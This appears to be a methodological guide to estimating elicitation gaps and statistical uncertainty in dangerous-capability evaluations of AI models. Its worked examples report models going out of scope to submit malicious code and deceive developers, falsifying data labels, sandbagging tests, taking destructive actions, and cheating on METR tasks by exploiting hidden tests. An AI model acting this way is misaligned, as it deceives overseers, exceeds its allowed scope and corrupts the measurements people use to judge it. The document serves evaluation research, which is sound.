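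METR tested GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering research questions. After its initial training, the model solved 5%. After OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions and use tools, it solved 30% with the same basic scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Each of the last two scores has a margin of error of 6 points, so by a rough calculation the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points.

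The first jump was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so testing a model before it has had this kind of training can underestimate its ability by a whole generation. The second result suggests that the remaining gap is much smaller once a developer has trained the model well. METR treated both figures with caution. It had chosen some tasks because a similar model could already do them, which probably exaggerated the gains. But the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities. Developers are less likely to have trained for those, so more room for improvement may remain there.

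### More computing time, higher scores

METR gave GPT-4 up to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt and found that scores had levelled off by that point. Newer models can benefit from far more. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI and the security firm Irregular had run on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only with more than 10 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

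Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate in AISI's tests by roughly the same amount, so each further point costs more than the last. Ordinary criminals could still afford an attempt with the full budget, which cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense for an evaluator comes from repeating such attempts over many tasks.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other subjects, testing six OpenAI and Anthropic models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each answer was correct and could try again. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. When the record of earlier work grew too long for a model to handle, the software replaced it with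 a summary.

Scores on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge) kept rising well past the usual computing budgets, although the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, but someone growing a virus may wait days to find out, so evaluators should not assume that a curve of score against computing from a hacking test applies to biology.

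Longer tasks also need more tokens. According to UK AISI, a task that takes a person an hour takes an AI agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80% success, rose from about 2 hours to 14. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, but 2 hours was clearly a serious underestimate.

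A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the gap has probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now train models extensively on the kinds of task that tests contain. The argument applies to elicitation that uses the same computing budget as the training did, so it doesn't conflict with AISI's finding that larger budgets help. The commenter also proposes using the model's performance on tasks it trained on as a rough upper limit for how well it could do messy real-world work with better elicitation.

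### When the computers change the score

In February 2026 Anthropic measured how much a test score depends on the computing resources available during the test (*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*). It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels, and the score was 6 percentage points higher with the most resources than with the least. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

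According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), the extra resources mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the model's ability, up to three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they helped the model solve problems it had previously failed. Evaluators should always fix crashes. How much more computing power they should provide depends on the threat, because an attacker can also rent a bigger machine.

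Such effects are hard to notice in a single run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on a software test varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked, so a faulty setup can look like bad luck. The Terminal-Bench team now first runs its tasks with plenty of spare resources, then picks a setting that doesn't affect the scores. Evaluators can do this between releases.

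Sometimes models fail because the task is faulty. Version 2.1 of the same benchmark corrected 28 of its 89 tasks, including some whose resource limits were too tight for a valid solution to finish. After the corrections, at least one model had solved each task, so at least some of the earlier failures did not reflect a limit on ability.

Faults can also force evaluators to drop tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, because of infrastructure faults. The best version of o3 scored 71% on those 477. Its score on all 500 would have been about 68% if it had failed the 23 missing problems and 72% if it had solved them. A report can give that range in one line to show how much the omission could have changed the score.

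### How evaluators have worded the gap

In a brief summary of its work on o1-preview, METR reported that the model did not exceed the best public models on METR's tests, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. Readers therefore know not to treat the score as a ceiling, but they have no estimate of how far the model's capabilities might exceed it.

METR's caveat on o3 and o4-mini was more specific. METR said it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and with simple scaffolds only, and added, "We expect higher performance [on benchmarks] is possible with more elicitation effort" (quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). Readers learn the cause and direction of the gap from this caveat. OpenAI's summary in the system card mentions known elicitation gaps only in general terms and omits METR's expectation of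 higher scores.

OpenAI describes its results for these models as a "lower bound" on what they can do, and repeats this under several individual tests. Models can usually do at least as well as their scores show, although leaked answers or grading errors can make a score too high. But readers can't tell from "lower bound" whether a score is 2 points too low or 40.

METR's June 2025 report on six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series is a better example to follow. METR disclosed that it had spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier ones. It allowed 8 million tokens per attempt for two of the DeepSeek models and 2 million for the other four. It also published a chart of time horizon against tokens used, and concluded that more tokens would not substantially help any model except Qwen2.5-72B, for which an unreliable connection had prevented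 longer runs.

METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. If METR spent more time on those earlier models, unequal effort could explain some of the apparent lag. Similarly, a reader discussing *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* asked whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have done better with more tokens, since its limit seemed to be 2 million and o3's 16 million. Reports can prevent such questions by listing the hours spent, scaffold, token limit and number of attempts for every model they compare.

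### Recording effort during a short window

The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators divide the tasks into three separate sets when improving a model's performance. They use two to five tasks for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Tuning on the scored tasks is one of the most common and consequential mistakes, because it fits the method to those particular questions.

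This division is hard to apply to a small test. With 40 tasks, only 8 to 12 would count towards the score, too few for a precise result. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. An evaluator with a week can do better by tuning on other tasks before the window opens and keeping nearly all 40 for scoring. METR did something similar in 2024, when it measured its improvements on tasks it had not used to develop them.

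The guidance also calls for a log of every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including settings the evaluator tried and rejected. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* provides the underlying procedure. The log should also include how much reasoning the model was set to do, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it, since some providers offer a version with a shorter memory or less precise calculations. Scores well below the developer's own on a few trial questions can reveal this. The evaluator should also record the staff hours spent on each change, so that the log is useful for estimating the gap.

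The network mainly covers tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves the interpretation of results and most questions about AI agents to other documents. For agents, METR (2024) proposed sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures, such as refusals, crashes and cut-off instructions, have an easy fix that works for every task. The evaluator repairs them and reruns the task, or counts the attempt as a success.
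- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on practice tasks, then lets those in the scored test stand.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another. An agent that checks every step, for example, avoids mistakes but may run out of tokens. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or work on them in practice and accept what remains.

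METR described the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. The scheme is still useful when time is short, because the evaluator can report two figures instead of fixing every fault. If a model succeeds in 10 of 40 attempts and spurious faults stop another 8, the raw score is 25%, and without the faults it could have been as high as 45%.

### Plotting score against effort

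An evaluator can chart score against tokens from a single set of runs. The evaluator runs each attempt once with the largest practical token budget, then counts how many attempts had succeeded by each lower limit. METR built its 2024 chart this way. The method requires that the model isn't told its limit, since a model that is told may use its tokens differently.

Suppose a test gives these results:

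| Tokens per attempt | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 26% | 32% | 38% |

The curve is still rising by 6 points with each doubling. If that continued, the model would reach 50% at 32 million tokens and 56% at 64 million. If the developer's threshold were 50%, the evaluator could not claim to have ruled the ability out, even though no measured score came near it. The projection is only a guide, because the curve must flatten eventually and AISI considers forecasting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones an unsolved problem.

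AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost usually falls as larger budgets allow the first successes, then rises as more money goes to dead ends. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible guide to what an attacker would find economical. That budget is less suitable for ruling out an ability, since a government or a determined group might pay ten times as much for a single success.

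Staff effort should have its own chart. The evaluator can make one by recording the score on the tuning tasks after each half-day of work on the prompts and scaffold. If the last half-day added 5 points, more work would probably have raised the score further. METR's chart for DeepSeek and Qwen covers tokens but not staff time, and METR acknowledged that a different scaffold might have worked much better.

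Comparing models requires equal effort on each, including equal token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing successive models over the same wide range of budgets, because newer models tend to gain more from extra computing and a low limit can hide the improvement. If there is no time to retest every old model this way, evaluators can at least rerun one on the current setup to check whether changes in the software or machines have shifted the scores.

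### When a flat curve is misleading

A score that has stopped rising as the evaluator puts in more effort is good evidence that further effort with the same methods won't help. It is much weaker evidence that the model has reached its limit, because the evaluator may not have found the methods that would raise the score further.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or on the number of steps can make performance plateau. The first check is therefore how the failed attempts ended. If many stopped at a time limit, a larger token budget could not have helped them. A larger budget also won't help if the scaffold cannot summarise earlier work, because a long attempt will fill the model's context window and stall.

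If the attempts ended naturally, the evaluator can change something else, such as the scaffold or whether the model is told its answers are correct, and see whether the curve starts rising again. The evaluator can also give the model part of the solution, which can show what is missing. OpenAI tried this with o3 on two simulated computer networks. The model broke into neither on its own or with a rough plan, but it broke into both when OpenAI supplied part of the code. The unaided score therefore understates how far an attacker who could write that code would get with o3.

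METR recommends asking another team to try to beat the first team's score. Even one day of work by that team could expose an obvious oversight. A low score on easy tasks also suggests poor elicitation, since a model that can't do simple work is probably being held back by its setup.

If none of this raises the score, the evaluator can report that two teams and three scaffolds reached the same plateau. This is much stronger evidence than one flat curve, but it applies only to the methods tried. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau for seven models on two simulated attacks, of 7 and 32 steps, within the budgets tested, so a flat result on a similar task is a reason to check the setup first. None of these checks can rule out that the model is underperforming on purpose.

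### Choosing a safety margin

The margin is the evaluator's estimate of how much higher the score could go with the effort a real attacker might make. In the example above, the projection from 8 million to 64 million tokens gives a margin of 18 points. The number of attempts stopped by spurious faults gives another estimate, and the improvement that later work achieved on a previous model gives a third. These estimates overlap, so adding them would count some of the gap twice. It is better to start from the largest credible estimate and explain any adjustment.

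Old figures are a poor guide to how much ability a test missed. METR suggested that its 2024 measurements could support "very approximate estimates" of performance after more elicitation, but the 8-point gain came from GPT-4 on fairly easy tasks. In AISI's hacking results, extra tokens alone increased the time horizon sevenfold. Any margin taken from earlier work should come from a recent model tested on the same kind of task with a similar starting score, since an 8-point gain means something different at 2% than at 50%.

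Too large a margin can also do harm, by leading to costly safeguards on a harmless model. The evaluator should therefore show the measured score beside the calculation. For the example, the report might read: "The model scored 38% after 30 staff hours of elicitation, with up to 8 million tokens per attempt. The score was still rising. We think 50–60% is plausible with 64 million tokens, so we cannot rule out that the model meets the 50% threshold."

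METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. Evaluators who had only a few days may be unable to sign this, and should then state which part they cannot declare. METR also recommends checking the projection against what the model later does. Evaluators who rerun a few tests one month after each release, with a larger budget and better tools, will soon have their own record of how far their first scores fell short.

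## Stating statistical uncertainty when there are few runs

The safety margin allows for ability that a test failed to bring out. The measured score is also uncertain, because a different set of similar tasks, or another run of the same ones, could have given a different number. Suppose the 38% in the earlier example came from 19 successes on 50 tasks, each tried once. The 95% confidence interval would run from 26% to 52%, which includes the 50% threshold even before the evaluator adds any margin for elicitation.

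If evaluators repeated an evaluation many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were chosen and how the model answered, but not for weak elicitation, a checkpoint that differs from the released model, a faulty scoring rule, or a model that behaves differently when a task looks like a test. Any of these can put even a very narrow interval around the wrong number, so evaluators should report doubts about them separately and never present "95%" as their confidence in the overall judgement.

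### These tasks, or all tasks like them

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard methods from other sciences to tests of language models. He treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The model has an average score on each task, x, and its individual attempts vary around that average with variance σ². With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the overall score is:

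Var(score) = [Var(x) + (mean σ²)/K] / n

More attempts shrink only the second term. The first reflects differences between tasks, and only more tasks can reduce its effect.

Whether the first term belongs in the calculation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3), which separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of tasks in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential tasks similar to those.

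For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so the first term drops out. The table shows how much this changes the margins of 95% intervals for 50 tasks whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an assumption Miller uses in his examples.

| Attempts per task | Margin for these 50 tasks | Margin for all tasks of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±11 points | ±14 points |
| 5 | ±5 points | ±9 points |
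| 20 | ±3 points | ±8 points |

Going from 5 attempts to 20 takes four times as much compute and barely improves the values in the last column. An evaluator with time to spare would do better to add tasks.

Safety claims nearly always concern the wider set of tasks, since an attacker won't keep to the evaluator's 50. The last column is therefore the one to report. Even that margin assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the threat, and evaluators don't draw hacking challenges at random from all possible hacks. The narrower margin suits questions about the tasks themselves, such as whether a second checkpoint does better on them than the first.

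Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three public question sets: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, explains that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed set of questions). The calculation is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on a wider set of questions), but less precise than methods that use several attempts per question. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report that doesn't specify which one it means could support either conclusion.

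### Intervals that work with 20 tasks

The usual formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of results. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is inaccurate when there are few results, most obviously so when a model fails every task. In that case p is zero and so is the margin, which makes the evaluator appear certain that the true success rate is zero.

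*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated test results, each with between 3 and 100 questions and a known true success rate. At 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also did poorly.

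Two alternatives worked well. One is the Wilson interval, where z is 1.96 for 95%:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The other is Bayesian. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S successes in n attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also tried the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval. Its coverage never falls below the stated level, but it is usually wider than necessary.

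| Result | Standard formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 2 of 20 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 3.0% to 30.4% |

The intervals in the last three columns are close enough that the choice between them rarely matters. The Wilson interval is a sensible default. The exact interval is reasonable for ruling out a danger, because an interval that is too wide is then safer than one that is too narrow.

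Miller recommends the standard formula and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases. He was writing mainly about tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, for which Bowyer and colleagues also accept the formula, so they disagree less than it seems. Dangerous-capability tests often have a few dozen tasks, and Bowyer and colleagues are right to reject the formula for tests that small.

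### Repeated runs count for less

Sixty runs could be 60 tasks tried once each or 12 tasks tried five times each. The second design gives less information about the wider set of tasks, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The same problem arises when several questions share a passage of text or a simulated network. Statisticians call these groups of related results clusters.

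Miller adjusts for this by adding a term to the usual variance for how much results in the same cluster vary together. An evaluator can't guess the size of the adjustment without looking at the data, because it differs widely between tests. On results from Anthropic's models, it made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times as large for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large for another reading test.

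A quick way to see the effect is to calculate an effective sample size. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task:

effective sample = total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, five attempts at a task are worth one.

The simplest safe method is to average the attempts at each task and treat each task as one observation. With very few tasks, however, even cluster-adjusted standard errors are too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters reached the right coverage at every sample size.

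Mixed models estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so results on one question help to interpret results on the others. NIST found that they gave tighter intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but they require extra assumptions. They can also reveal differences that an average doesn't show. Models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their answers to the same question were more consistent on the task about tables of data than on the one about logical fallacies. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a related approach to predict performance over 60 attempts from only five, and reports that it cut the average error from 13.65 points to 1.42 on a set of 3,600 GPQA tasks. Simple averages did better on the two smaller datasets for estimating performance over five attempts or fewer.

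When an evaluation has to be done in a week, a mixed model is worth using only if somebody has already written and checked the code, because averaging by task takes minutes.

### When nothing went wrong

Suppose an evaluator looks for sabotage in 60 independent runs and finds none. If the true rate were r, the chance of 60 clean runs would be (1 − r)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

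r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, roughly equal to 3 divided by the number of runs, here 3/60, or 5%. The two-sided interval used elsewhere would end at about 6%, so the report should name the method.

If the 60 runs are 12 tasks tried five times each, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 60/3, or 20, and the bound rises to about 14%.

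| Design, with no failures in 60 runs | Correlation within tasks | Effective sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, once each | none | 60 | 4.9% |
| 12 tasks, five times each | 0.2 | 33 | 8.6% |
| 12 tasks, five times each | 0.5 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 12 tasks, five times each | 1 | 12 | 22.1% |

The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from these runs, because sixty identical results contain no variation to measure. The evaluator has to estimate it from earlier models' results on the same tasks, or assume a value and state that assumption in the report. Because the correlation is uncertain, it would be reasonable to report the bound for correlations of both 0.5 and 1.

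An evaluator needs 299 independent runs without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 0.1% bound takes 9,000 runs over 1,800 tasks, far more than most short evaluations can manage. Even that bound may not be reassuring, because if people use the model ten million times in similar situations, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures.

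The bound is also not the probability that the model has a dangerous tendency, which depends on how likely that was before the test.

### Working through a published count

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises an AISI test of whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 samples. Its actions in the tests included submitting malicious code to open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, it did so in 2 of 500.

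The first rate is 12.0%. If the 499 samples were independent, the Wilson interval would be 9.5% to 15.2%. But several samples may share a scenario, and the summary doesn't give the number of distinct scenarios. The next table shows the interval under different designs, all assuming a correlation of 0.5.

| Assumed design | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 499 scenarios, one sample each | 499 | 9.5% to 15.2% |
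| 100 scenarios, about 5 samples each | 166 | 7.9% to 17.8% |
| 50 scenarios, about 10 samples each | 91 | 6.8% to 20.3% |
| 20 scenarios, about 25 samples each | 38 | 5.1% to 25.9% |

Stating the number of scenarios would take half a line, and without it a reader can't tell whether the true rate might be one in seven or one in four.

The effect of the instructions is easier to establish. For 2 of 500, the interval is 0.1% to 1.4% if the samples are independent, and its upper end is about 5% with 50 scenarios. Neither interval overlaps with the corresponding one for the vaguer instructions, so the explicit ban almost certainly made a difference. None of these intervals estimates how often Astra would do this in real work, because AISI chose difficult cases and the model often considered that it might be in a simulation.

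Apollo's test of the same model is a more extreme case. In a simulated research task about model welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives an interval of 0.11% to 0.27%. Apollo found no false labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which puts the upper bound there at 0.015%. These figures are precise for this task, but as evidence about data falsification in general, the 30,000 runs are closer to a single observation. Apollo itself thought the low rates were weak evidence about Astra's alignment, given that testing lasted only three days and Astra so often suspected it was being tested.

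### Comparing two models

When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract one score from the other task by task, then calculate the interval for the average difference. Hard tasks tend to pull both scores down, and subtraction removes that shared effect. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. The method requires results for each task, which is a good reason to keep and share them. When there are few tasks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the same comparison.

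Before testing, the evaluator can also work out the smallest difference the test is likely to detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is:

smallest difference = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ²A/K + σ²B/K)/n]

Here ω² is the variance between tasks of the difference in the two models' average scores, and the σ² terms are each model's variance between attempts at the same task. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. He uses a variance of 1/9, but his assumptions imply 1/12, which gives about 730 questions. Short evaluations have far fewer. With 40 tasks of evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' average scores, one attempt per task can reliably detect only differences of at least 29 points. Five attempts per task lower this to 17 points, and no number of attempts can lower it below 13.

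Rare events make comparisons imprecise even in large samples. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, which OpenAI reported as a 53% reduction. The precision of that figure depends far more on the 107 flags than on the 54,218 tasks. If the flags were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 30% to 69%, which is good evidence that the rate fell but weak evidence that it halved. A paired analysis would narrow the interval if the monitor flagged both models on many of the same tasks, while accounting for clusters of similar tasks would widen it.

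Evaluators who make many comparisons will find some differences by luck. If two models are identical, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. Free software such as evalstats, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), can widen the confidence intervals to allow for this. The paper's simulations suggest that it is hardest to control false alarms without missing real differences when there are around 15 items.

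### Forecasting what the test was too small to see

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce bad behaviour, even if none of them does so in testing. A count of zero doesn't capture this difference, so an evaluator who can measure it has more information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the share of the model's answers to that prompt that show the behaviour. A prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour on the first try might still produce it once in a thousand tries.

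The method converts this probability, p, into a score for each test prompt, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest-scoring prompts, then extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Over a broader range of sample sizes, it was within that range in 72% of cases. A forecast that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

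A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.1% could mean 0.01% or 1%, and the method doesn't produce its own interval. It depends on ten prompts, so a different test set can shift the answer. It also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test, which is doubtful when attackers learn from their failures. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model handles billions of requests.

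The method may also need more runs than a short evaluation allows. Evaluators can calculate the probability of one fixed answer with little compute if the developer shares the model's word probabilities. Otherwise, they must sample each prompt repeatedly. Collecting 100 answers to each of a thousand prompts is feasible in a week of chat tests, but not when every run is a hacking task that takes hours. In a short evaluation, the forecast is best used as a warning. Evaluators have a reason to doubt a clean result if the forecast predicts failures at the expected scale of use, but they should still report the zero-count bound if it predicts none.

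### What system cards report

Practice varies even within a single document. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for Astra's results on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For two tests of deliberate underperformance, it gives Wilson intervals and the sample sizes, which were 400 questions and 50 tasks, each sampled three times. This is better than a bare percentage, but Wilson intervals assume independent results. If OpenAI pooled all 1,200 answers in the first test, the intervals are too narrow. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the correct intervals would be about 40% wider.

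Other results in the card have neither an interval nor a number of runs. In simulated office work without the usual confirmation rules, Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 0.0% came from 100 independent tests, the upper bound would be 3.0%, and Astra might be no better than Sol. With 1,000 tests, the bound would be 0.3%, which would be a clear improvement over Sol. OpenAI warns, about another test with no observed attacks, that a zero rate doesn't establish how the model would behave in real settings. Adding the number of runs would let readers judge how far to trust the zero even within the test.

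One card can't show how common these omissions are, but they fit a wider pattern. *evalci* (2026), which introduces another free statistics package, says that model evaluation research has largely reported scores without error bars. The error bars that are reported may be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software gives standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which means the correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

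### NIST's draft advice on claims

NIST has also drafted practical, voluntary guidance on reporting, AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the initial public draft appeared in January 2026 and comments closed on 31 March. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial draft in July 2026, so evaluators should cite AI 800-2 as a draft unless they have checked for a final version.

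According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, the draft asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far. Like AI 800-3, it separates variation in the model's answers from variation in the choice of test items. It also warns that the statistics may not account for the prompt format or test conditions, so a qualified claim has to mention those in words.

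In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to go further than the draft and recommend reporting the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, trying each task five times. A model that averages 70% may always fail the same tasks or may fail unpredictably, and a developer can prepare for the failures only in the first case. The researchers also argued that a single run should never serve as proof of reliable ability. That is right for a company deciding whether to depend on a model, but not for tests of dangerous abilities, where one valid success is enough to show that the model has the ability.

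For the 12-task sabotage test, a qualified claim might read: "We saw no sabotage in 60 runs (12 tasks, five attempts each). Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the rate on similar tasks could be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% bound). This figure does not account for the possibility that the model recognised the test, or for differences between our tasks and real use."

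## Reporting a measurement that may not be valid

A model's score may not reflect its ability if the model cheated, the tasks were too easy, or it held back on purpose. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, and more runs of the same test won't fix it. METR found so much cheating in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it published three estimates of the model's ability without endorsing any of them.

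### What a time horizon measures

METR had set out to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating success to task length:

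P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A 2-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each 2-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

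### Three estimates for one model

METR defines cheating as any behaviour that raises the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold, so the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

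| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

In full-time work, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success overstates ability, since real work seldom comes with a hidden answer to copy. Dropping the attempts can bias the result because Sol didn't cheat on a random selection of tasks. It left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

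A made-up example shows why the scoring rule can have so large an effect. Suppose a model solves 80% of 4-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 45% of runs, cheats in 25% and fails in 30%. If cheating counts as failure, the curve through those two points gives a horizon of 13 hours. If the cheating runs are excluded, the success rate on the 16-hour tasks is 60% and the horizon is 28 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is 141 hours. No task in this example is longer than 16 hours, so the last figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which makes two of its three estimates for Sol unreliable by that standard.

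The two published intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, but reporting that overlap as the answer would be a mistake, because neither interval includes the uncertainty about whether its scoring rule is correct.

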